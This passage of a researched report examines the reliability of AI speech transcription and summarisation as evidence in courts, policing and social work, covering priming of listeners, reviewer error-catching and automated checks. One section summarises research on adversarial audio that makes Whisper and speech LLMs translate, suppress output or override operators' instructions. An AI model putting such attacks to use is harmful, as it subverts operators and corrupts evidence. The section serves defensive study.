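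*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) presents a recogniser that writes an analysis of what the speech is about before it writes the transcript. It can also take background information from the user. This should help with technical terms and unclear names. In a criminal investigation, however, investigators would supply this information, and the recogniser could then transcribe an unclear word as the one they were hoping for.

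### Summaries that stand in for the record

A summary does no harm if readers know it is a summary and have access to the original speech. Both conditions can fail quickly in a busy office. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* suggests that "transcription tool" may be the wrong name for many current products, since they also summarise, write reports or support decisions. An organisation that buys one to save typing may end up with documents on file that no person wrote.

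In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a study based on interviews in 17 British local authorities. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, describes the findings. Social workers had caught errors ranging from "gibberish" around names to false reports that a client had suicidal thoughts. In one case, reported by Social Work Today, a worker used a transcription tool to create a summary, which suggested that the client was thinking about suicide, although the worker said the client had never mentioned it.

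This is a documented failure in real casework, and a misheard word is an unlikely explanation because, by the worker's account, the client hadn't raised the subject at all. But this is one person's account from a small study, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The social workers who took part were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools, which gave them more time with families. The study could collect only the errors they had noticed.

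Parker reports that some workers spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. The tools had spread fast by then, with 85 local authorities using a single product in 2025. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* finds many parallels with probation, where Justice Transcribe summarised over 1.5 million meetings in less than a year. The true error rate is unknown, but if one summary in 10,000 contained an invention as serious as this one, about 150 people would have a false entry in their file.

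A false entry about a parent's suicidal thoughts can reach a family court. Before a court in England can place a child in care, it must find that the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and the parent's suicidal thoughts may form part of that evidence. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent then says "I didn't say that", the court has no recording to check. Lefley adds that a dishonest parent could also take advantage of the missing audio by blaming the software for an accurate note.

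*Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* describes how the Canadian province's auditor general tested medical note-taking products from 20 vendors on simulated conversations. Nine products invented patient information, including referrals for blood tests or therapy. Twelve recorded information incorrectly, and 17 missed key details about mental health.

These numbers count vendors whose product failed at least once, so they don't give the share of notes with an error. Almost twice as many vendors had a product that omitted something as had one that invented something. A product could omit a person's distress as easily as invent it. A reviewer may recognise an invented referral as false, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing.

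Summaries can also mislead when every sentence in them is true. Social Work Today mentions research on summaries of long-term care records from an English local authority. Some models consistently played down women's health problems compared with men's, and were much more likely to use words such as "disabled" and "complex" for men. The summaries came from written records, not speech. Anyone comparing a single summary with its file would probably find nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only across many cases. The same could be true of a tool that describes one group of defendants as "denying" an offence and another as "explaining" what happened, though nobody seems to have looked for that.

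### Sounds designed to switch the task

The task switches described so far were accidents or features, but in 2024 Raina and Gales showed that someone could also cause one deliberately. They used adversarial audio, which is sound designed to make a speech model produce output its operator did not ask for, to make the model perform a different task. Earlier research had mostly used such audio to spoil a transcript or force a chosen phrase into it.

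In the attack scenario, the operator has set Whisper to transcribe, and the attacker can't change that setting. The attacker can only add a short sound before the speech, and the same sound has to work on recordings the attacker has never heard. To prepare it, however, the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

The researchers tested Whisper medium, a mid-sized version, on French speech. Without the sound, none of the output was in English. Language-detection software gave the output an average probability of being English of 42.9% with the weakest version of the sound and 98.2% with the strongest. Weaker versions were meant to be harder to notice, but they were less effective at switching the output to English.

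Those percentages are averages, and each recording either switched completely or did not switch at all, so 42.9% means that about 43 in every 100 recordings came out in English and the rest stayed in French. There were no half-translated transcripts to make a reader suspicious. The strongest version also worked on German, Russian and Korean, with averages above 95%.

For French, the resulting translations were about as good as those Whisper produces when an operator requests a translation. They were worse for the other three languages, partly because Whisper added text. For Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one when the sound was absent. In a witness statement, those words would make a plain description read like a concession.

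Ma and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to speech models built on large language models. A fixed sound could suppress the output or override the written instruction, with success rates above 95% in the most effective tests. Some sounds suppressed the output mainly for women, or mainly for speakers of one language, and left most other speech unaffected. To test whether a sound could override an instruction, the researchers asked the model for a French translation, and the sound made it transcribe the English instead. A court would fear the reverse, where the model is asked for a transcript and translates. The researchers too needed access to the model's internals, and they did not test whether an attack would work without it.

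Both studies are laboratory demonstrations on public collections of speech. Neither describes an attack on evidence in a legal case, and it is not known whether anyone has ever tried one. Both papers call for defences but offer none. One partial defence is to use a recogniser trained only to transcribe. The sound can only trigger a task that the model has learned, so it could not make such a recogniser translate, although an attacker might still be able to spoil the transcript.

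This is a poor way to tamper with a case. The attacker must know which model the court or police force uses. Whisper's internals are public, but those of many commercial models are not, and Raina and Gales did not test whether a sound made for one version of Whisper works on another. The attacker must also alter the recording before it is transcribed, and the added sound stays in the file, where an expert could find it. Raina and Gales added the sound digitally, so their results don't show that playing it aloud in an interview room would work.

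An attacker would gain little from all this. The sound makes the system translate other languages into English, so there is nothing to translate in an interview that is already in English. It also doesn't let the attacker control the content of the translation. Someone with access to an exhibit could do more damage by cutting out a sentence. At most, an attacker could expect to remove the speaker's original wording from the transcript, which might help if the case depended on an ambiguous word or a disputed interpretation.

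But a court can lose the original wording in the same way without an attacker, if someone selects English from a menu.

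## How reading a transcript changes what listeners hear

People who have read a transcript tend to hear its words in the recording, an effect that linguists call priming. Playing the recording may therefore not reveal a transcript's errors. Most of the evidence comes from disputes over human transcripts, especially police transcripts of covert recordings.

### Sound and expectation

Listeners understand speech by combining the sounds with what they know about the context. Harrington explains in written evidence to the House of Lords, *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, that people rely more on context when the sounds are hard to make out. They can then easily become convinced they heard a word because it fits the case.

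Listeners rely on context to understand even clear speech, more than most people realise. Fraser, in *Forensic Transcription*, describes cutting three instances of the word "year" out of a fairly good recording and playing them to an audience. Nobody could identify the word or even tell that it was the same in all three clips. When Fraser played the whole utterance, everyone recognised "year" at once.

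Knowing about priming does not stop it. The comedian Peter Kay plays audiences the song lyric "just let me state for the record" and suggests that the words are "just let me staple the vicar". People hear the suggested words even though they know those can't be the lyrics. That knowledge keeps them from believing what they hear. A court listening to a covert recording usually has no such knowledge, because it is using the recording to find out what happened.

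Priming can also help, because someone who knows what a conversation was about may correctly hear words that a stranger can't make out. Detectives often do hear more than outsiders, and some courts accept their transcripts as informal expert opinion, but a false hearing feels the same to any listener as a correct one.

### The Bain emergency call

In 1994 David Bain telephoned the emergency services in New Zealand to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A jury convicted him of the murders a year later. Nobody at that trial noticed anything special about four seconds of heavy breathing in the call. A police officer digitising the recording for a retrial in 2009 thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing.

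Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was mistaken, but they disagreed about what, if anything, Bain had said. After long legal argument, the jury heard the call without those four seconds and found Bain not guilty (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021, *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*).

The recording later became public, so researchers could test what a jury might have heard. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) revealed evidence about the case in stages to participants, who numbered 190 according to Fraser's summary (2011). Virtually none heard the phrase before the researchers suggested it. Afterwards, around 30% of those who received the suggestion heard it, and about half of that 30% still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had rejected it.

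The other group first encountered the phrase in that same explanation, which said the experts had ruled it out, but 14% of them heard it anyway. A correction that repeats the false words can therefore suggest them to listeners.

Participants who heard the phrase were more likely to think the caller was guilty. Participants who had said at the start, before they knew of any murder, that they didn't trust him were also more likely to think so. People who already distrusted the caller may have been readier to hear a confession, so these correlations don't show how many verdicts the phrase itself changed.

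Fraser and Kinoshita later ran a shorter experiment with 50 students, most of them from a forensic linguistics course. Everyone first listened without any suggestion. Half then read that some people hear "I shot the prick" and listened again. They then did the same with "I can't breathe", a more plausible but unproven reading. The other half got the two suggestions in the opposite order.

Nobody heard "I shot the prick" at first. Around half of each group accepted the phrase after reading it, and most of them were confident, although many had just been confident of hearing something else. In the group that read this phrase first, all but one of those who accepted it changed their minds again when they read the next suggestion. A listener's confidence therefore appears to be weak evidence that a word is in the recording.

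The suggestions also led people to hear speech where they had heard none. At first, 19 of the 50 reported no words in the breathing. That number fell to seven after one suggestion and six after two.

Courts sometimes give a jury both sides' versions and let it choose. Fraser and Kinoshita think a false version can distract listeners from a better one. Of the students who read "I can't breathe" first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already read the false confession. But those percentages represent 21 and 17 students, a difference too small to prove much. The stronger reason to doubt the courts' practice is that so many students changed their minds to match whichever version they had just read.

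The paper's subtitle refers to lawyers and judges, but its experiments did not test any. Fraser has played the same clip to many of them in talks without measuring the effect. Judges are probably susceptible to priming, since it is part of ordinary speech perception, but these experiments do not show how susceptible they are.

### The "pact" recording

In an Australian murder trial, the verdict depended on what the defendant had agreed with a man whom another court had already convicted of the killing. The defendant was guilty of murder if they had agreed to commit it together, but of a less serious crime if they had agreed only to conceal it. In a detective's transcript of a covert recording, which was whispered and very indistinct, the defendant says, "At the start we made a pact." The jury convicted him of murder, and he received a 30-year sentence.

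The defence consulted Fraser in 2011, after using up its appeals. Fraser concluded that the phrase fitted neither the individual sounds nor the rhythm of the speech. The other evidence was circumstantial, so the phrase was the only direct evidence of any pact. An application to review the conviction was rejected on the grounds that the trial had followed every required procedure. Fraser accepts that it had, and the judge had even listened to the recording personally. The jury may have relied on words the defendant never said, though the transcript's error doesn't prove that he was innocent of murder.

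*The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) reports two experiments with this recording. When participants knew nothing about the case, nobody heard anything like the phrase unprompted, and suggesting it had only a weak effect. When participants first read a story similar to the one told at the trial, a majority accepted the phrase, and many let it influence their verdict. The phrase then seemed to confirm the story that had made it believable.

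Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, invented a phrase, "Adelaide bank account", that roughly matched some syllables elsewhere in the recording. The 76 participants, all native English speakers with at least average hearing, first transcribed one minute of audio without help. Fraser then asked one group to find the invented phrase and the other to find the detective's phrase.

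| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before any suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Said they definitely heard it after the suggestion | 25 of 37 | 6 of 39 |
| Said they thought they heard it | 12 of 37 | 5 of 39 |
| Wrote it in a second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

Everyone who looked for the invented phrase found it. It had an advantage over the detective's phrase, because 19 people had already heard "bank account" on their own. Nobody knows what the speaker said, but Fraser does not think it was the invented phrase, because that phrase does not account for other syllables around and between the ones it fits.

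The suggestion also changed what participants wrote for a different part of the recording. Before it, 3% had written "bank" for the first 15 seconds. Afterwards, 37% of those who transcribed the audio again wrote it, and several commented that they could hear more now that they knew the subject.

Fewer than a third of listeners accepted the detective's phrase when they did not know the story of the case, so people do not always hear what they read. A false phrase is most persuasive when it roughly fits the sound or when the listener already has a reason to expect it.

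### Whether a warning helps

Fraser was involved in all of these experiments and also campaigns for changes in the law, so independent evidence is valuable. For a Canadian psychology thesis, *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence*, Giroux (2022) tested people on many short, innocent sentences that had been made hard to hear. For example, "I made sure he was buying" could become "I made sure he was dying".

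In the first study, 417 people wrote down what they heard. Those who knew nothing about the speakers turned 23% of the sentences into something incriminating. When Giroux told others that the recordings were wiretaps of criminal suspects, the figure was 31%. The description of the speakers alone caused this difference, without any false transcript.

Another study tested the instruction that Canadian judges can give jurors about transcripts: "you are to go by what you hear for yourself". Most of the 409 students listened to 48 degraded sentences while reading false, incriminating transcripts, and some also received the instruction. They later heard the sentences again without the transcripts and wrote down the words.

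Students who had received the instruction made fewer incriminating errors than those who had not when the second hearing followed immediately. The instruction made no difference when the hearing came a week later, even though Giroux had reminded them of it. Many trials last longer than a week, and jurors may return to a recording during their deliberations after the court has taken the transcript away, so a warning may be least useful when they decide the case.

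### Drug weights and gym weights

Some false transcripts are discovered because someone asks for an independent one. In a case that Harrington describes, police thought the people on a recording were discussing drug weights. Richard Rhodes of the Forensic Voice Centre, a private British laboratory, produced a new transcript, which showed that they were discussing how much they could lift in the gym. Talk of numbers and kilos would presumably fit either subject, so a listener's expectations could determine how they heard the rest.

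Harrington thinks the police transcript could have reached a jury if nobody had brought in an expert. Rhodes has seen good police transcripts, but also some that supply words for passages containing no speech. Experts often enter a case late, after investigators have relied on the police version.

A bad transcript can damage a prosecution as well as a defence. In the late 1990s, Fraser reviewed a transcript that included the word "heroin" several times and found no phonetic evidence for it in any of those places. Fraser's testimony helped the defendant win an acquittal, but Fraser was uneasy about the result because the speakers might still have been discussing drugs without using the word.

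### Police interviews on paper and in court

Police interviews are usually easier to hear than covert recordings, but the people who judge them often do not listen to them. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, has studied the written records of interviews in England and Wales. In a 2018 report based on a small sample, Haworth traced the evidence through four stages, each of which can change it: the conversation, the recording, the transcript and the reading in court. Haworth told the Public Services Committee in September 2025 that essentially nothing had improved since.

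Much of the change happens when typists summarise. One force calls its typists "audio summarisers". The typists Haworth met were dedicated and could talk knowledgeably about duress, consent and the points a prosecution must prove. They had learned this by listening to interviews, but nobody had trained them to decide which parts mattered as evidence.

A summary can hurt a suspect in a way that is hard to detect. Courts in England and Wales may draw an unfavourable conclusion when a defendant relies on a fact they did not mention to the police. Haworth pointed out that the typist may have left out a fact the suspect did mention.

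Punctuation can also change the evidence. In an invented example, a suspect's "Yeah" means something different after the accusation "You were there." than after the question "You were there?" An officer once told a typist not to use question marks, and after that neither she nor anyone who joined her group used them. Other typists in the same force were horrified to learn of this, and some typists put a question mark after everything an officer said.

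Reading the transcript aloud in court adds another layer of interpretation. *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts* compares this to translating a translation back into its original language, which typically produces a different text. The reader has to supply the pauses and emphasis that the typist left out. In "I didn't hit her", stressing "hit" can suggest that the speaker did something else to her, while stressing "her" can suggest that he hit someone else.

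Both readers usually represent the prosecution, so one side decides how both speakers sound. Haworth does not accuse the readers of deliberately distorting anything. Haworth said the defence could object, but knew of no case in which it had. Haworth could find no good reason for reading transcripts aloud, and suspects the practice survives from a time when courts had trouble playing cassette tapes.

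Several people may assume that someone else has checked the record. In one police force, typists certified the transcripts but sent them to officers for checking. The officers believed they must not touch a document someone else had certified, so perhaps nobody checked them. As a barrister, Haworth once received a file 30 minutes before a trial and had to choose between reading it and trying to listen to a 45-minute interview.

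Haworth would rather courts used the recordings, which preserve how a person spoke, but that requires decent equipment. Lord Bradley, a member of the committee, had served on a jury in Manchester that could not hear a child's video evidence, so the court adjourned and gave the jurors a transcript.

### How experts transcribe

Experts in forensic speech analysis try to control what they know about a case and when they learn it. According to Harrington, they typically start with no information and receive details that someone has judged relevant only after writing several drafts of the transcript. Two or more people nearly always take part. In some laboratories one person drafts and another checks, while in others each writes a separate version and they compare the results.

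The experts acknowledge when a passage is unintelligible, and a report sets out the limits of the recording and the transcript. Rhodes estimates that each minute of indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 minutes to transcribe this way. At that rate, a 45-minute recording would take 45 to 75 hours, which is too long for police to spend on routine interviews.

Transcribers who start without information about a recording can be given some later. In *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts*, Fraser argues that withholding all context can also cause errors, because transcribers need reliable background to understand speech. It is difficult to supply that background without also supplying the investigators' theory.

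An outside transcriber's independence is also easily lost if police edit the transcript. Before the retrial of Jason Roberts for the murder of two police officers in Australia, an outside agency prepared transcripts of covert recordings, and detectives then amended them. McMahon and Fraser (2023) report in *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings* that the judge gave the amended versions "particularly limited weight" and listened to the disputed passages. But they argue that looking at a transcript while checking the audio is likely to prime the listener.

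Expert transcripts can be wrong too, and their accuracy is hard to measure without a known correct version. Fraser mentions anecdotal evidence that phoneticians are not always better than other people at transcribing. Acoustic measurements cannot settle every dispute. Speech scientists sometimes hold competitions to read a short, clear phrase from a picture of its sound, and many guess wrongly even with a strong hint about the topic. Acoustic analysis is better at ruling out a suggested phrase than at finding the right one.

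When Harrington gave evidence, British regulation did not require these experts to prove that their methods worked. The case for their procedure therefore rests mainly on research on priming, and less on measured error rates.

### What carries over to machine transcripts

Suspicions about the speakers don't normally affect speech recognition software, so they wouldn't cause it to transcribe a conversation about the gym as one about drug dealing. Investigators could introduce that bias by giving the software a list of likely words. The software can still produce incriminating text by accident. In a test Harrington cites, one commercial system transcribed "dragon curry" in a noisy pub recording as "drug coverage".

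There is no obvious reason why a false phrase in a transcript should influence a listener less because software wrote it. James Tompkinson, a linguist at the University of York, warned the Public Services Committee that software could produce words that fit the sounds and so prime people to hear those words.

The larger difference is sound quality. Most of the priming experiments used audio that is hard to understand without help, while courts and police mostly want software for hearings and interviews, where the sound is clearer. Clear sound gives listeners a better chance of rejecting a wrong word. The judge in *United States v. Smith* rejected one, but that is a single case, and we know of it only because the judge noticed the error.

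The best evidence on clear sound comes from another of Giroux's studies. It had 458 participants and used sentences at three levels of audio quality, including undegraded recordings. One group read a false, incriminating transcript just before hearing each sentence, then had to verify it by typing what they heard. This is much like an officer's task when checking a draft.

Participants who had read an inaccurate transcript made more incriminating errors than those who had seen no transcript, at every level of sound quality. Giroux had expected no such difference for the clear recordings. Participants had to type quickly, so some may have typed words they remembered from the transcript without mishearing the recording. Either mistake would leave the false words in an evidence file.

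The "Adelaide bank account" result suggests that the most dangerous machine errors are those that roughly fit the sound, since that is why the phrase persuaded everyone. Speech recognition often makes such errors, as the York study of clear recordings found. In an example from Harrington, "He does a cooki- he does cooking now" became "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." A reviewer who has read that version will hear most of it in the recording.

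Priming may also lead listeners to hear words that the software invented. If it transcribes a breath or a creaking chair as "yeah", a reviewer might hear a faint "yeah", much as some students heard words in Bain's breathing only after a suggestion. None of the experiments described here tested this with machine output. They also examined false words, not missing ones, so they do not show whether someone reading along would notice a missing sentence.

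Software also changes when people first see a transcript. Harrington warns that some evidence storage systems can produce a transcript at the click of a button, and that it could prime the officers working on a case. A typist has to listen to the recording first, but an officer who reads an automatic transcript before listening can no longer hear the recording without its influence.

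## Whether reviewers and software notice a false transcript

Public bodies that use speech recognition generally accept that a person must check the output. Priming is a reason to doubt that this check works, but only tests with real drafts can show how many errors people leave in.

### How many errors people correct

Researchers at the University of York gave people a machine transcript and asked them to find and correct its errors. Harrington told the Lords committee that in one passage the speaker had said "But yeah, no" and the software had written "Yeah I know". Only 40% of participants corrected this error, although it turns a denial into an acknowledgement. "No" and "know" sound the same, so the only audible differences are the short words "But" and "I".

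In an experiment summarized by Harrington and colleagues, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good. Harrington and James Tompkinson presented a pilot study, which may be the same experiment, at a conference on investigative interviewing in July 2026. Neither account gives the number of participants or indicates whether they could replay the recording. The results show that serious errors can survive a review, but the accounts have too little detail to give a reliable rate.

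*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports a German experiment in which 36 native speakers corrected three Whisper transcripts, each covering three minutes of speech. Whisper had got about 6% of the words wrong, which would be 28 errors in a transcript of 466 words, the average length in the collection. Participants corrected the text while the recording played and could not replay it. Without help from the software, they removed 47% of the errors on average, which would leave about 15 of those 28. They still rated the transcription quality at 5.9 out of 7.

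Several people correcting a transcript together can still leave errors in it. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 20 groups of three correct the captions of a ten-minute science video as it played. The groups reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2% on average, and the best group reached 5.2%. They tried four ways of dividing the work, such as taking turns or giving one person delayed audio to proofread, and found no significant difference between them.

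Both tests were harder than ordinary checking because participants could not pause the recording, so a reviewer who can pause it should do better. Kuhn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people tended to correct the errors that most affected comprehension, so the text improved more than the error rate suggests. This tendency is useful for captions but less so for evidence, because a false phrase such as "Yeah I know" is easy to understand and therefore less likely to be corrected.

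Correcting text live also takes attention away from what people are saying. In the captioning study, 33 participants reported that they could not follow the video's content at all. The editors answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who had only watched. A barrister who corrected a transcript during a hearing would presumably miss some of the evidence, which would defeat one of the main reasons for using the software.

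### Why checking becomes cursory

The experiments tested people who knew they had to find errors. Staff who review drafts every day have other work to do, and most drafts look fine. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on AI note-taking in medicine, argues that these conditions encourage people to check less. An organisation buys the software to save time, so staff feel pressure to check quickly. They often review a note after several similar appointments, when they may no longer remember exactly what the patient said. Omissions and small shifts in meaning are then hard to spot.

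Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable solution to over-reliance on automation. Their article reports no experiment, but some hospital results fit its argument. In a trial covering 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, doctors in training edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

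Medical Economics (2026) describes another pilot, in which 94.7% of AI-drafted notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits. Those doctors may have read the notes and found nothing to change. But a reviewer would see about 18 notes without serious errors for every one with a serious error, which makes it harder to stay alert. The notes were summaries for medical files, so applying these results to police or court transcripts is an inference.

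Reading the draft can also change what reviewers remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory and perceptions of it 24 hours later. Errors in such a report can distort both, according to the researchers' conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*. Actively reviewing the report partly protected against this. An officer who checks an interview summary from memory may therefore be relying on a memory that the summary has already altered.

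### The time a proper check takes

Correcting an automatic transcript is usually quicker than typing one from scratch. According to research cited by Harrington and colleagues, people often need four to ten times the length of a recording to transcribe it. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) reports that the parliament's editors took about 3.3 times the length of the audio to correct automatic transcripts. At those rates, a 45-minute interview would take about two and a half hours to correct, or three to seven and a half hours to transcribe from scratch.

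The Icelandic figure is old and comes from parliamentary speeches, and individual times varied widely. Editors often complained about the punctuation, which newer systems may handle better. Still, the advantage seems real. Kuhn and colleagues cite a finding that correction is more efficient when the error rate is below 30%, and current systems are well below that rate on clear speech.

The danger is that managers expect a much larger saving. In the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Tompkinson said that one police force had 14 full-time transcribers who produced 80 to 90 interview transcripts a week, and another had seven who produced 29. Each transcriber therefore produced about six a week at the first force and four at the second. At the Icelandic pace, someone working 37 hours a week could correct about 15 interviews of 45 minutes each. If a force expected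 30 a week, the reviewer would have only about 75 minutes for each, barely enough to listen once and replay a few passages.

None of these studies compares the errors left after someone corrects a machine transcript with those left after someone types one from scratch, which is the comparison a court most needs. People who type from scratch also make mistakes, though not from reading a machine's version first. The annotators of HALAS, a collection of real cases of invented text, often found mistakes in the reference transcripts that came with the recordings.

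### Comparing the language of the audio and the text

Automatic checks could help because software doesn't get tired or rush. But each check compares the transcript with something else, and can find only errors that show up in that comparison.

Software can look for translations by using one program to identify the language in each stretch of audio and another to identify the language of the text. An Arabic answer that appears in English would produce a mismatch. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to sort Whisper's training data. The comparison could also reveal the attack by Raina and Gales, which made French speech appear in English in the transcript, unless the added sound also misled the language detector.

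The language detector for the audio should be separate from the recogniser, because if Whisper has mistaken Arabic for English, its own language label will match the English text. Detection is also weaker on short answers, since a single word such as the German pilot's "Gut" contains little evidence of the language.

If a 30-second stretch of an interpreted interview contains an Arabic answer and the interpreter's English version, a detector that gives the stretch one label may choose English and find no mismatch. Checking each speaker's turn separately would be better, but the software would have to separate the speakers correctly. There seems to be no published test of this check on interpreted interviews, and Barański and colleagues excluded foreign-language audio from HALAS.

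This check also cannot find a wrong word, a missing qualification or an invented "yeah" when the speech and text are in the same language.

### Matching speech with text

Another check uses a speech detector to find when people are talking, then compares those times with the times in the transcript. A mismatch suggests that the transcript omits speech or includes invented text. This should catch long omissions, such as the eleven seconds that CrisperWhisper left out in the York study, and inventions such as a "thank you" in the middle of a silence.

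But the check depends on accurate times. Harrington and colleagues found several errors in the times that CrisperWhisper gave for individual words, although its developers advertise improved timing. The speech detector can also be wrong. In *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role* (2022), Loakes ran a program called WebMINNI on the recording of the band rehearsal. It labelled the question "are we fine to go there" as non-human noise and part of another sentence as silence, but treated some trumpet notes as speech sounds. On a recording like that, the check would miss real omissions and raise false alarms.

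The check also fails if it uses the same speech detector as the transcription product. If that detector classifies a whispered "I think" as silence, the recogniser never receives the words, and the check finds no speech to compare with the text.

Harrington reports that software has left out overlapping speech, and sometimes the remarks next to it, even when a person could easily hear the words. If an officer and a suspect talk at once and only the officer's words appear in the transcript, the check finds both speech and text at that moment, so it doesn't flag the omission.

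A translation passes for the same reason. A summary usually would not, because a twelve-word transcript of four minutes of speech should look suspicious. But text length is a poor way to detect shorter inventions. Barański and colleagues tested a measure that compares the length of a machine transcript with that of the correct one. It scored no more than 0.62 at distinguishing invented text from genuine text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

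### Fitting words to sound

Forced alignment takes a finished transcript and finds where each word fits best in the recording. Researchers use it to locate words and speech sounds quickly. In court, a transcript with a precise time beside every word could look as if software had confirmed it, but Loakes warns that people can technically align a transcript with any audio.

The reason lies in what the program calculates:

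$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} P(x, a \mid w)$$

Here *x* is the recording, *w* is the transcript, and each *a* is one way of dividing the recording among the transcript's words. The program treats the transcript as given, so it does not test whether the speaker said those words. It returns the most probable division, *â*, even when every division fits badly.

When Loakes gave WebMINNI the verified transcript of the band rehearsal, it misplaced more words than it placed correctly. For example, it aligned "from the top" with a stretch of drumming and laughter. Because the transcript was correct, the test only shows that WebMINNI can misplace words that were spoken, but the same procedure would also match a false phrase to some part of the audio. On the clear recording, the alignment was mostly accurate, apart from a few words near the start.

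A better check would compare how well the sound fits the transcript with how well it fits the most likely alternatives. Suppose a passage of audio fits "I didn't push him" a thousand times better than "I did push him" (an invented figure). If the transcript has "I did push him", the software should flag it. The comparison works less well when the two versions sound similar, and it cannot distinguish "no" from "know". In the York study, 68.5% of word substitutions sounded at least partly like the words they replaced.

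### Confidence scores

Many products score each word from 0 to 1, which is meant to indicate how likely the word is to be correct. The obvious check is to flag every word that scores below a chosen level. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with nine recognisers, including Whisper and products from Amazon and Google, on 90 English recordings. They chose the best level for each transcript, which gave the method an unrealistic advantage because nobody can do this without the correct text.

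Even so, the flags caught only 36% to 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. The best level for flagging words also varied, from an average of 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google, so a police force could not reuse the same rule after changing supplier. A missing word has no score, so the researchers had to leave 7,489 missing words out of the test.

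Their correction experiment also tested whether flagging words helps reviewers. Participants removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of words, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. Neither underlining result differs significantly from the result without it. With the lighter underlining, people were more likely to correct an error if it was underlined, but they did not remove significantly more errors overall, so they may have paid less attention to the words that weren't underlined.

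Confidence scores indicate errors more reliably for whole transcripts than for single words. For all nine recognisers, transcripts with lower average scores tended to have more errors. A supervisor could use the average to decide which recordings need more checking time, but a high average would not show that a particular answer was transcribed correctly.

### A second system

If two speech recognisers produce different words for the same passage, at least one must be wrong. A second recogniser may also reveal that the first translated the speech instead of transcribing it, especially if the second can only transcribe.

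Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistake. Both may output a likely word when the sound is unclear, and both may have been trained on similar material. Barański and colleagues found that all seven systems in HALAS had thirteen invented words and phrases in common, including "yeah" and "but". The three versions of OpenAI's Whisper produced very similar sets of invented phrases. Nvidia's Parakeet differed most from the others, but it also produced those thirteen.

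Suppose each of two systems invents text in 2% of pauses. If their errors were independent, both would invent text in the same pause once in every 2,500 pauses. But a creaking chair that makes one system write "yeah" may well make the other write it too. A false admission would then appear in both transcripts, and a lawyer might take the second as confirmation of the first.

Products with different names can also share a speech recogniser. Loakes notes that Descript used Google's speech service and a research service at the Bavarian Archive for Speech Signals relied on outside providers including Google. A buyer who wants an independent second opinion has to ask which recogniser each product uses.

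Someone also has to settle the disagreements between the two systems by listening to the recording. A 45-minute interview might contain 6,000 words, so if each system gets 5% of them wrong in different places, there will be up to 600 differences to check. The reviewer will have read both versions before hearing each passage, and this could prime them and influence which one they choose.

### Detectors of invented text

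The best dedicated detector on HALAS missed about four in ten instances of invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. A simpler method, flagging text that a language model rates as improbable, worked poorly because invented text is often short and fluent.

A supplier could make such a detector sound much better by quoting its accuracy, the share of all clips it classifies correctly. The best detector's accuracy was 86.4%. But the published scores imply that this version of Whisper invented text for only about 15% of the test clips, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 85% of the time.

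A larger share of the detector's alarms would also be false in ordinary use, where inventions are rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips contain an invention, roughly the rate Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024. The detector would catch about 59 of them. If it wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the other clips, as it did in the test, it would also raise some 860 false alarms. A reviewer would have to check more than 900 clips, and about 94% of them would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate may be lower on easier audio, so this calculation is probably pessimistic.

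### Which checks find which failures

The table rates each check against five kinds of failure. Experiments directly support only some of the ratings, mainly those for confidence scores, detectors of invented text and human correction of wrong words. The other ratings are inferences from how the checks work.

| Check | Plausible wrong word | Invented text | Omission | Translation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
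| Person correcting against the audio | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Language comparison | No | Rarely | Rarely | Usually, if the passage is long enough | No |
| Matching speech with text | No | Mainly during silence | Long gaps | No | Usually |
| Alignment, using the quality of fit | Rarely, if the words sound alike | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Usually |
| Confidence scores | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
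| Second, unrelated system | Sometimes | Unless both invent it | Unless both omit it | Usually, if it can only transcribe | Usually |
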